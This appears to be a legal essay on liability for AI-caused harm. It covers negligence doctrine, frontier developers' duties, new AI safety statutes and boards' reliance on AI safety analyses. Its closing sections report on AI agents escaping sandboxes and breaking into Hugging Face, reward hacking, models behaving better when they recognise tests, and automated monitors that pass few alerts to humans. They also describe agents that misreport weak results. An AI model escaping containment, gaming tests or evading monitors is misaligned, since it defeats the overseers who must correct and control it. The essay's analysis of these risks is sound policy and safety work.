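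*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) created a more radical exception. Workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, could not show which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords let them recover from any employer whose breach had materially increased their risk. The taskforce's drafters suggest that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to take a similar approach. Berz doubts that *Fairchild* can be a general solution, and notes that the Supreme Court reaffirmed its narrow limits in 2012. Her view seems right for most tools. Science could not identify which fibers had caused the cancer, whereas an expert can often rerun a program, and if someone has deleted the data needed for that, *Keefe* is the more natural remedy. Even under *Fairchild* the added risk must be material, and in *Johnstone* an increase of 0.1% or less was too small.

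### Who pays the patient

If the court finds both the hospital and VitalSign's maker liable for Mr. Park's death, English law lets his family collect the full damages from either. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, and a court divides the damages according to each one's responsibility. If the damages are £1 million, the maker's share is 40% and the family collects from the hospital, the hospital pays £1 million and recovers £400,000 from the maker. If the maker is bankrupt, the hospital bears that loss. In American states where each defendant pays only its own share, the family would bear the loss instead.

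An English hospital can owe the full sum without having been careless itself, because its duty to its patients is non-delegable. The taskforce concludes, according to Mishcon de Reya, that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from an AI tool even if its decision to allow the tool was reasonable. Liability is less clear if nobody was careless. In 2013 the Supreme Court described a non-delegable duty as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work does it carefully, so a hospital might not breach that duty if a carefully built tool makes an unavoidable error.

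The hospital can claim a contribution under the 1978 Act only if the maker would itself have been liable to the patient. The taskforce thinks a developer may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that its errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. Otherwise it may not be liable, because strict product liability in Britain covers goods, and software on its own probably does not count as goods. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with embedded AI might qualify but a chatbot would not. It therefore advises hospitals to get a promise from the supplier to cover such losses.

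### Terms that leave the decision to the user

Makers' contracts often provide that the tool only assists and that the user makes the final decision, as HeartWise's license did. Whittaker reports that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability among the companies in an AI supply chain. Such a term can therefore determine whether a hospital or a maker pays.

The contract term has less effect on the patient, who never agreed to it. English law does not let a business use a contract term to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The term can still be evidence of who was supposed to do what, which helps a maker whose user could check the output. A court should give it little weight in Mr. Park's case, because Dee had no alert to check.

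### A jury divides the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) tested this defense. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in the Florida Keys with its driving aid, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

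Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was responsible for watching the road and his foot was on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Records also mattered in this case because Tesla had said it could not find certain data from the crash, which an expert for the plaintiffs recovered from the car's computer.

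In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Under Florida law Tesla did not have to pay his share of the compensation, about $86 million.

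These percentages measure blame, not the probability that each party caused the crash. If McGee had looked up, he would probably have stopped. The jury could also conclude that the crash would not have happened if Tesla had restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. Both failures could therefore pass the but-for test. The jury in the Cali case similarly divided responsibility among an airline and two suppliers.

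Later that month, Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict and said it would appeal. The verdict is therefore better evidence of how jurors may divide blame than of what Tesla will finally pay, and it does not bind other courts.

Neither victim was at fault, but users of automated advice sometimes injure themselves. When they are partly to blame, English courts reduce their damages for contributory negligence. In the taskforce's example, someone follows an AI's driving route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. Many American states bar claimants who were mostly to blame from recovering anything. Florida adopted that rule for most negligence cases in 2023, so a driver there who was 67% responsible for his own injuries would recover nothing for negligence, even if the system's maker was responsible for the rest.

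## What duty a frontier developer owes

Naibel Benavides Leon was not a Tesla customer, but the company still had to take reasonable care for people its cars might hit. It is less clear whether a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, owes a similar duty to people who don't use its models. Suppose a developer has an AI system assess whether a new model is safe to release (an AI safety analysis). The analysis wrongly rates the model as safe, the developer releases it, and someone who has never used it dies as a result. A court must find that the developer owed that person a duty of care before it can consider whether the developer's reliance on the analysis was reasonable.

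### The argument for a duty

The American Law Institute's general Restatement on physical harm starts from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of such harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care, even toward people who are not customers. English law also usually imposes a duty on people whose own actions foreseeably injure someone. Training and releasing a model are actions, so a developer is not like a bystander who fails to help.

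The duty can extend to harm that other people inflict. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced a stranger's car off the road, killing the driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created a foreseeable danger, even though the station had not told anyone to speed.

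Frontier developers would struggle to argue that they could not foresee serious harm, because they test their models for it. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Act lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way a model could do this. A developer that assesses this risk in writing has shown that it foresaw that kind of harm. Developers would also find it hard to call break-ins by their agents unforeseeable, because developers' own agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

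### Misuse by other people

The developer's best argument is often that someone else chose to do the harm. English law seldom holds one person liable for another's deliberate wrong. As quoted by Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer failed to use a power to prevent the misuse when it should have. It adds that the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports more flatly that misuse breaks the chain of causation, but the quoted passage allows for exceptions.

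The drafters compare the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* questions the comparison because misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences. Unlike a knife manufacturer after a sale, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. This control brings it closer to the drafters' exception for people with the power to prevent misuse. A developer that lets anyone download the model gives up most of that power, so it has more reason to be careful before release.

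The drafters think it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it built a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm the model could do. They expect such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a company sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably end up in Bangladesh's dangerous shipbreaking yards. The Court of Appeal held that the company arguably owed a duty to a worker there. It did not decide that the duty existed, so the case would mainly help a claimant against a developer get to trial.

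American courts have also refused to impose a duty on makers of dangerous products. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers did not owe shooting victims a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed handguns. The court was concerned that there were too many possible claimants and that the makers had little control over the criminals. A developer could argue that nearly any model creates a similarly large group of possible claimants. How much control it has over users is a question of fact, and its records of blocked requests and closed accounts would be evidence that it has some.

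### Uses the developer did not expect

People use the same general-purpose model to draft letters, write software and summarize medical notes. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce's drafters think its developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Deka Chambers reports that a duty may exist where a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. So if a company built VitalSign on a general-purpose model and never tested it on septic patients, Mr. Park's family would have a better claim against that company than against the model's developer.

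The exception for insufficiently tested uses makes sense when the company that builds the product should have done the testing. It should not extend to uses that only the model's developer could test, because a developer could then avoid a duty by not testing. For example, a company that licenses a model usually cannot repeat the developer's tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, and may not know what the developer found.

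The division also creates a risk for the company between the developer and the customers. A&O Shearman notes that this company may be liable to its customers but unable to recover from the model's developer, whose contract may exclude such claims.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, which was still under way in July 2026, may clarify what developers owe to their own users. Adam Raine's family claims that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about suicide methods, and argues that OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. Even a clear victory for the family would not settle what a developer owes to people who don't use its product, because Raine used ChatGPT himself.

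### Harm the model causes by itself

A developer has a weaker defence based on misuse when no human chose the harmful act. Pinsent Masons quotes the drafters' view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Deka Chambers explains that the drafters compare an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation.

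In the English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a supervised trip slipped away at night while their supervisors slept and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty because its officers had control of the young men and damage was very likely if they escaped. A developer that runs AI agents in its own test environment has similar control over them. If an agent escapes and disables a hospital's computers, the developer can't blame a customer or a criminal for the harm.

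A developer might still argue that its engineers could not have predicted what the agent did. Deka Chambers reports the drafters' view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict. The strength of this argument depends largely on how specific the prediction has to be. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* suggests that foreseeing the general kind of accident is enough, so a developer that knew its agents sometimes entered systems without permission would gain little from showing that the agent got in by a new method.

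The drafters' two observations seem to conflict for frontier models, which are both very general and increasingly autonomous. Generality makes developer liability less likely, while autonomy makes it more likely. The observations are easier to reconcile if generality matters mainly when someone uses the model for a harmful purpose, and autonomy matters when no one does.

Issuing updates could also create a duty. According to A&O Shearman, the drafters think a company that has actively issued updates to fix risks is more likely to have assumed responsibility for those risks. This appears to reward companies that leave faults alone, but A&O Shearman argues that such a company would increase the chance of harm and could be in breach if it owed a duty anyway. Frontier developers already change their models and safeguards often, so few could claim not to have intervened.

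### Losses without physical injury

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their income. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor carelessly cut an electricity cable that supplied a steelworks. The steelworks recovered for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the profit on four more batches it could have made while the power was off. In 2019 the California Supreme Court similarly refused to let businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove away thousands of residents.

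If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid, a patient whose ventilator stopped could have a claim against the developer, but a restaurant that lost a week's trade probably would not. Most of the cost of a large cyberattack may be financial loss like the restaurant's, so even a clear duty of care could leave the developer liable for only a small part of the total.

### The American Law Institute and its critics' alternatives

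The Institute's project on AI has the same focus on bodily injury and property damage. When it began in October 2024, there were too few court decisions to restate, according to *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (American Law Institute, 2024). The Institute is therefore writing Principles, which are mainly recommendations to legislatures, agencies and companies but can also address courts when an area of law is new. Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale lead the drafting. The Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* still describes the project as work in progress and presents no adopted text that a judge could cite.

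Scholars disagree about whether negligence is the right basis for liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the American Law Institute's site, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for developing and releasing general-purpose models. Many other scholars favor strict liability for commercial suppliers because they think AI's opacity will make carelessness too hard to prove. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, on the same site, objects that these scholars ignore how much strict liability would increase the cost of compensating victims through insurance.

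Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a different problem. A disaster could cost more than the developer can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and the developer and its insurers can pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected liability is only $5 million. Under Hand's formula, the developer should take a $20 million precaution that removes the risk, but it would lose money by doing so. Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned into disasters, so that developers pay for the larger risk in cases where they can afford the damages.

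Weil's argument is about incentives and does not show that current law imposes this liability. But it suggests that a court should not assume that fear of lawsuits made a developer careful enough.

### Where a court would find the standard

Once a court finds a duty, it has to decide what reasonable care requires. Frontier AI has few major developers and little settled custom, so *Bolam*'s responsible body of opinion might consist largely of the defendant's rivals.

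The most convenient evidence is the developer's own safety framework, which sets out how the developer will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. American courts commonly let plaintiffs use a company's internal rules as evidence of what was practical, without treating a breach as automatic negligence. American Airlines' training on new waypoints served as similar evidence in the Cali litigation. If a framework required experts to review each release but the developer relied on an AI safety analysis alone, the developer would have to explain why expert review was no longer necessary.

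Developers could object that holding them to their own frameworks punishes the company with the most ambitious one. A court can reduce that risk by asking why the developer adopted a rule. Skipping a step that engineers considered essential is worse than skipping one that the company added for publicity. A modest framework is also a weak defense, because companies write these documents themselves.

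If a developer's framework is modest, comparing it with rivals' practice can help a court judge it. Suppose four of five developers have human experts repeat part of the testing for biological weapons, at a cost of $300,000 per model, while the fifth relies entirely on an AI system's reading of the results. The fifth would struggle to argue that human testing was impossible or ruinously expensive. But if all five had stopped using human experts because they were racing one another, the comparison would show little about whether the fifth was careful enough, and a judge who followed *The T.J. Hooper* could find the whole industry careless.

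### Statutes and voluntary commitments

New laws provide more evidence, though most leave injury claims to ordinary negligence law. The table shows the status of these laws as of October 2026 and includes two voluntary schemes.

| Measure | When it applies | Risk assessment or audit | Effect on civil liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Published framework and summaries of risk assessments; no compulsory audit | No right to sue for a violation |
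| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Published framework; no compulsory audit | No right to sue for a violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Published framework and annual independent audit | No right to sue for a violation |
| California SB 813 | From January 1, 2027 | Voluntary assessment by organizations the state designates | An audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive |
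| California AB 1405 | Auditor registration from January 1, 2029 | Independence rules for auditors | Regulates auditors, not injury claims |
| EU code of practice | Since 2025, for companies that sign | Assessment of systemic risks, usually with outside evaluators | Creates no claim for victims |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Legally unenforceable |

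California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only the state attorneys general can enforce them, and that audit requirements were dropped from the California and New York laws. Penalties in Illinois, as in New York, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the RAISE Act's starting date.

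SB 53 has no private right of action, so a victim cannot sue for a violation itself, but she can still sue for negligence and use the violation as evidence. In California, a court may presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so breaking a promise in a framework could count as a violation. The victim would still have to prove that keeping the promise would have prevented her injury.

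Illinois will provide the most useful records. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of this kind. The bill's engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from tying the auditor's pay to the result. Auditors would get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, and would assess the developer's internal controls in detail in their report.

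The audit covers compliance with the law, including its requirement that the company follow its own framework. It would not necessarily establish that a model was safe. If a framework let the company rely on an AI safety analysis without checking it, an auditor could report full compliance even though the analysis was wrong.

The Illinois bill also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published an AI system's mistaken conclusion might need this exception. The attorney general and the developer would then argue about whether it was reasonable to trust the system, the same question a court would decide in a negligence case.

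SB 813 is the only one of these laws with an express rule about evidence in injury cases. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a voluntary framework. By January 1, 2028, a California agency must set out how it will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. An early version of the bill, from 2025, would have given developers a defense to some injury claims if these organizations had certified their models. The enacted text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. It also creates no liability solely for failing to meet one of the scheme's standards.

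A good audit gives a developer useful evidence, but a victim can still show that the auditor missed something or that the developer changed the model afterwards. Courts treat regulatory approval of a medical tool in roughly the same way. SB 813 defines an auditor as a person or organization, so a developer could not present its own AI system as an independent verifier. An auditing firm could still use AI in its work, and a court might then have to ask how carefully the firm had checked that AI.

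CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, and registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Violators can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, signatories agree to write a safety framework, assess risks before release, decide whether those risks are acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The code does not give victims a legal claim, but a separate EU directive extends strict product liability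 to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A European victim of a defective model may therefore not need to prove negligence.

The White House accord has the least legal force. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Forbes. Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the accord, but a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that six leading companies thought outside audits were practical. That would make it harder for one of them to argue that an audit was too burdensome.

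### Can directors rely on an AI system's report?

The decision to release a frontier model may go to the company's board. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise.

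An AI system does not fit this list. It is not an officer, employee or committee, and without legal personality, it is not another "person" either. An outside company that used AI to test the model could qualify if the board had good reason to trust the company's expertise.

Section 141(e) also protects reliance on the corporation's records, and an AI safety analysis saved in the company's files is arguably a record. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would let directors avoid the conditions on relying on outside experts by filing an expert's report before reading it.

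Directors' reliance is much easier to defend when a human employee presents the analysis. If the head of safety has studied it, tested its main conclusions and formed her own opinion, the board is relying on her report, and her use of an AI system need not matter any more than her use of a spreadsheet.

But the presentation cannot be a formality. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who had not studied the sale documents. The Delaware Supreme Court denied them the protection of section 141(e), which requires "good faith, not blind, reliance". In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court held that shareholders can overcome this protection where a board used an expert by showing, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, did not reasonably believe the advice was within the expert's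 competence, or failed to consider an issue so obvious that the failure was grossly negligent.

Suppose the head of safety gives the board a 400-page analysis written by an AI system and admits that nobody on her staff can tell whether its central argument is right. The directors then know that her expertise does not cover the question they must decide. They would be safer if she told them which conclusions her staff had confirmed, which rested on the AI system alone, and whether anyone had disagreed.

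### What Boeing's board did not have

A board also needs a way to learn of dangers before someone asks it to approve a release. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* (1996), directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, and must not consciously ignore the warnings it produces.

Boeing's shareholders used this rule after the two 737 MAX crashes. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their claim against the directors go forward. At that stage, she had to assume that their allegations were true. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and management had no regular duty to report on it. When managers did mention safety, they chose what to tell the directors and focused on the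 effect on the business. The board first discussed the Lion Air crash more than three weeks later, on an optional call.

Boeing had safety engineers and had to follow the FAA's rules, but Zurn held that this did not amount to oversight by the board. Complying with SB 53 or SB 315 would likewise be only partial evidence that a frontier developer's directors were watching for danger. The board committee promised in the accord would address one of Boeing's gaps, but it would also need scheduled reports, minutes and a way for employees to reach it without going through the managers who want to release the model.

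That last channel matters more when a company uses AI to analyze safety. If the system that judged a model safe also wrote the board's summary, one mistake could affect both the assessment and the summary. The directors might never learn that two engineers had concluded the model was unsafe.

The *Boeing* case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing itself because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The victims' families received nothing from the settlement and had to bring their own claims. Directors breach their duty of oversight only if they act in bad faith, while a victim suing the company for negligence needs to show only that it did not take reasonable care.

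A frontier developer's directors could have a complete defense under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute while the company owed damages to the people its model had injured. The section protects board members, but the company is still vicariously liable if its head of safety is negligent. This is true even of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects, but the statute gives those people no right to enforce this duty.

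## How developers use AI safety analysis and how it fails

Whether a developer's head of safety was negligent would depend largely on what work she gave to an AI system and what she could have known about its weaknesses. Developers have published enough about both for a court to begin assessing the question. People still make the main decisions about training and release, but AI systems have already processed much of the evidence they see.

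### What AI systems now do

Developers train frontier models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, often another AI system, rewards the attempts that score well. The model can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI wants to reduce reward hacking by using AI agents and manual review to clean up training data, and by having graders penalize models that exploit their tests. People can review the data, but they could hardly approve every score a grader gives.

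AI systems also search for misaligned behavior, which is conduct the developers did not intend, such as deceiving a user. Anthropic's researchers use Petri, a tool in which one AI system places the tested model in difficult situations and another grades the transcript. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to break out of the sandboxes (isolated environments) where the company trains new models. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

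Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI uses other models to monitor a new model as it works. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. AI agents therefore largely decide which alerts reach the human responders, who then decide what to do about them.

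AI systems can propose repairs too. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, introduced an agent that fixes safety failures "with minimal human intervention".

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. The figure covers all AI research, not just safety. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure is a product of AI analysis. Outsiders have little to compare it with. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* pointed out in January 2026 that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

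People still decide whether to continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, each would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration, but by November it said it had introduced safety cases. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior leaders should review the document and each should be able to veto the run. The executives in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. In a lawsuit, that would make it easier to identify who relied on the analysis.

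### How little reaches a person

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* cites figures published by Anthropic showing that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human.

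No company could have people read 100,000 transcripts a week, so some filtering is reasonable. But the human reviewers cannot tell how good the filter is from the 50 transcripts they receive. If 200 of the flagged transcripts showed serious misconduct and the automated review forwarded 40 of them along with 10 false alarms, the reviewers would find that four in five of their cases were real. They might well be pleased with the system, although it had discarded 160 serious cases. To learn that, they would have to read some of the discarded transcripts.

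OpenAI tested its filter on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours after that point. This is good evidence that the new system would catch a similar attack, but weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind, because the engineers already knew what this one looked like. In September the system flagged a new incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

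The volume of work also puts pressure on human review. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A bottleneck gives a company a reason to review less, and it puts reviewers in the position of Vos's imagined judge with 1,000 machine recommendations.

### Repairing failures that have a test

The best evidence for relying on AI in safety work comes from problems that researchers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, complying with requests designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and concealing uncertainty.

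For each problem, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

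A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving one test and neglecting the others. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

On all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat the untrained model in almost all of the Petri audits.

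The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The participants covered seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the agents could see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the people could not. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a chance standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 5 points above the methods' true value. A developer that lets an AI system try many repairs and reports the best one's score would overstate the model's safety in the same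 way, unless that score came from a new test of the winner.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten problems, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the same sort of audit both guided the search and measured its success. Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

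The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which more fairly describes what a developer could cite the study for. The study supports using AI to repair a known fault that has a good test, but gives much less support to an AI system's conclusion that a new model has no unknown faults.

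### Questions with no answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research that has no ready-made score. They gave the agent, running on Opus 4.8, the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They then asked the researchers who wrote the original papers to review the agent's versions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

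The agents proposed sensible directions, close to those in the original research, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented the negative results as substantive findings. They also stopped after using less than half their budget.

In safety work, a test result that shows no harmful behavior is particularly dangerous because it looks like good news. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 uses, an analyst that runs 100 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The analyst would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A report of "no harmful behavior observed" after 100 tests may be true and still give the board almost no information about harms this rare.

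The agents' response to criticism is more worrying for anyone who relies on AI to check AI. They submitted their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and carried on with the same approach. In a safety analysis, a serious objection could similarly become a qualification on page 300, where the head of safety may not see it or may not realize that it undermines the conclusion.

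Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. Both companies have since released stronger models, so a developer using a newer one could argue that the results are out of date. The developer would need evidence that its model does better at this type of work. A higher score on benchmarks with known answers would not show that.

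Outside reviewers can sometimes see what a developer's analysis has left out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought the overall argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, a gap no benchmark would have exposed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'.

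### Models that recognize a test

A language model may behave better when its instructions or surroundings resemble a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell test transcripts from ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. A model that recognizes a test could change its behavior in response, but recognition alone does not prove that it does.

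Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. A model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, so the developer might have no document or line of code that reveals it.

Even a small difference in behavior can distort the results. Take a model that misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.5% of those it recognizes as tests, and assume it recognizes 80% of tests. The measured rate would be

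0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

which is less than a third of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the 1.4% more precise but no more accurate.

How an evaluator scores cheating can also change the results. A model might complete 60 of 100 tasks properly and pass another 20 by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator counts those 20 as failures and 80% if it counts them as successes. Someone assessing whether the model could carry out a cyberattack needs to know which rule the AI analyst used, since a model that finds unexpected ways around obstacles may be more dangerous than one that does the task as set.

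Developers already know that models can recognize tests. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models do this and setting thresholds that block a run. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected repairs that made a model more likely to notice it was being evaluated.

Ordinary use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, once employees began using it, failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests based on these failures and then restored limited access. Finding the failures during internal use was better than finding them after public release, but an internal agent with internet access can still injure outsiders.

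### Analysts that share the flaw

An AI system that assesses another model from the same company may fail for the same reasons as that model, unlike a blood test that a doctor orders to check a diagnostic tool. The two systems may have learned from similar data and similar graders, and one may even have helped train the other. If both learned that a certain kind of dangerous advice is harmless, the assessing system will approve that advice when the other model gives it.

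Using a rival's model may help less than it seems. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger, more accurate models from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that year that AI graders give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

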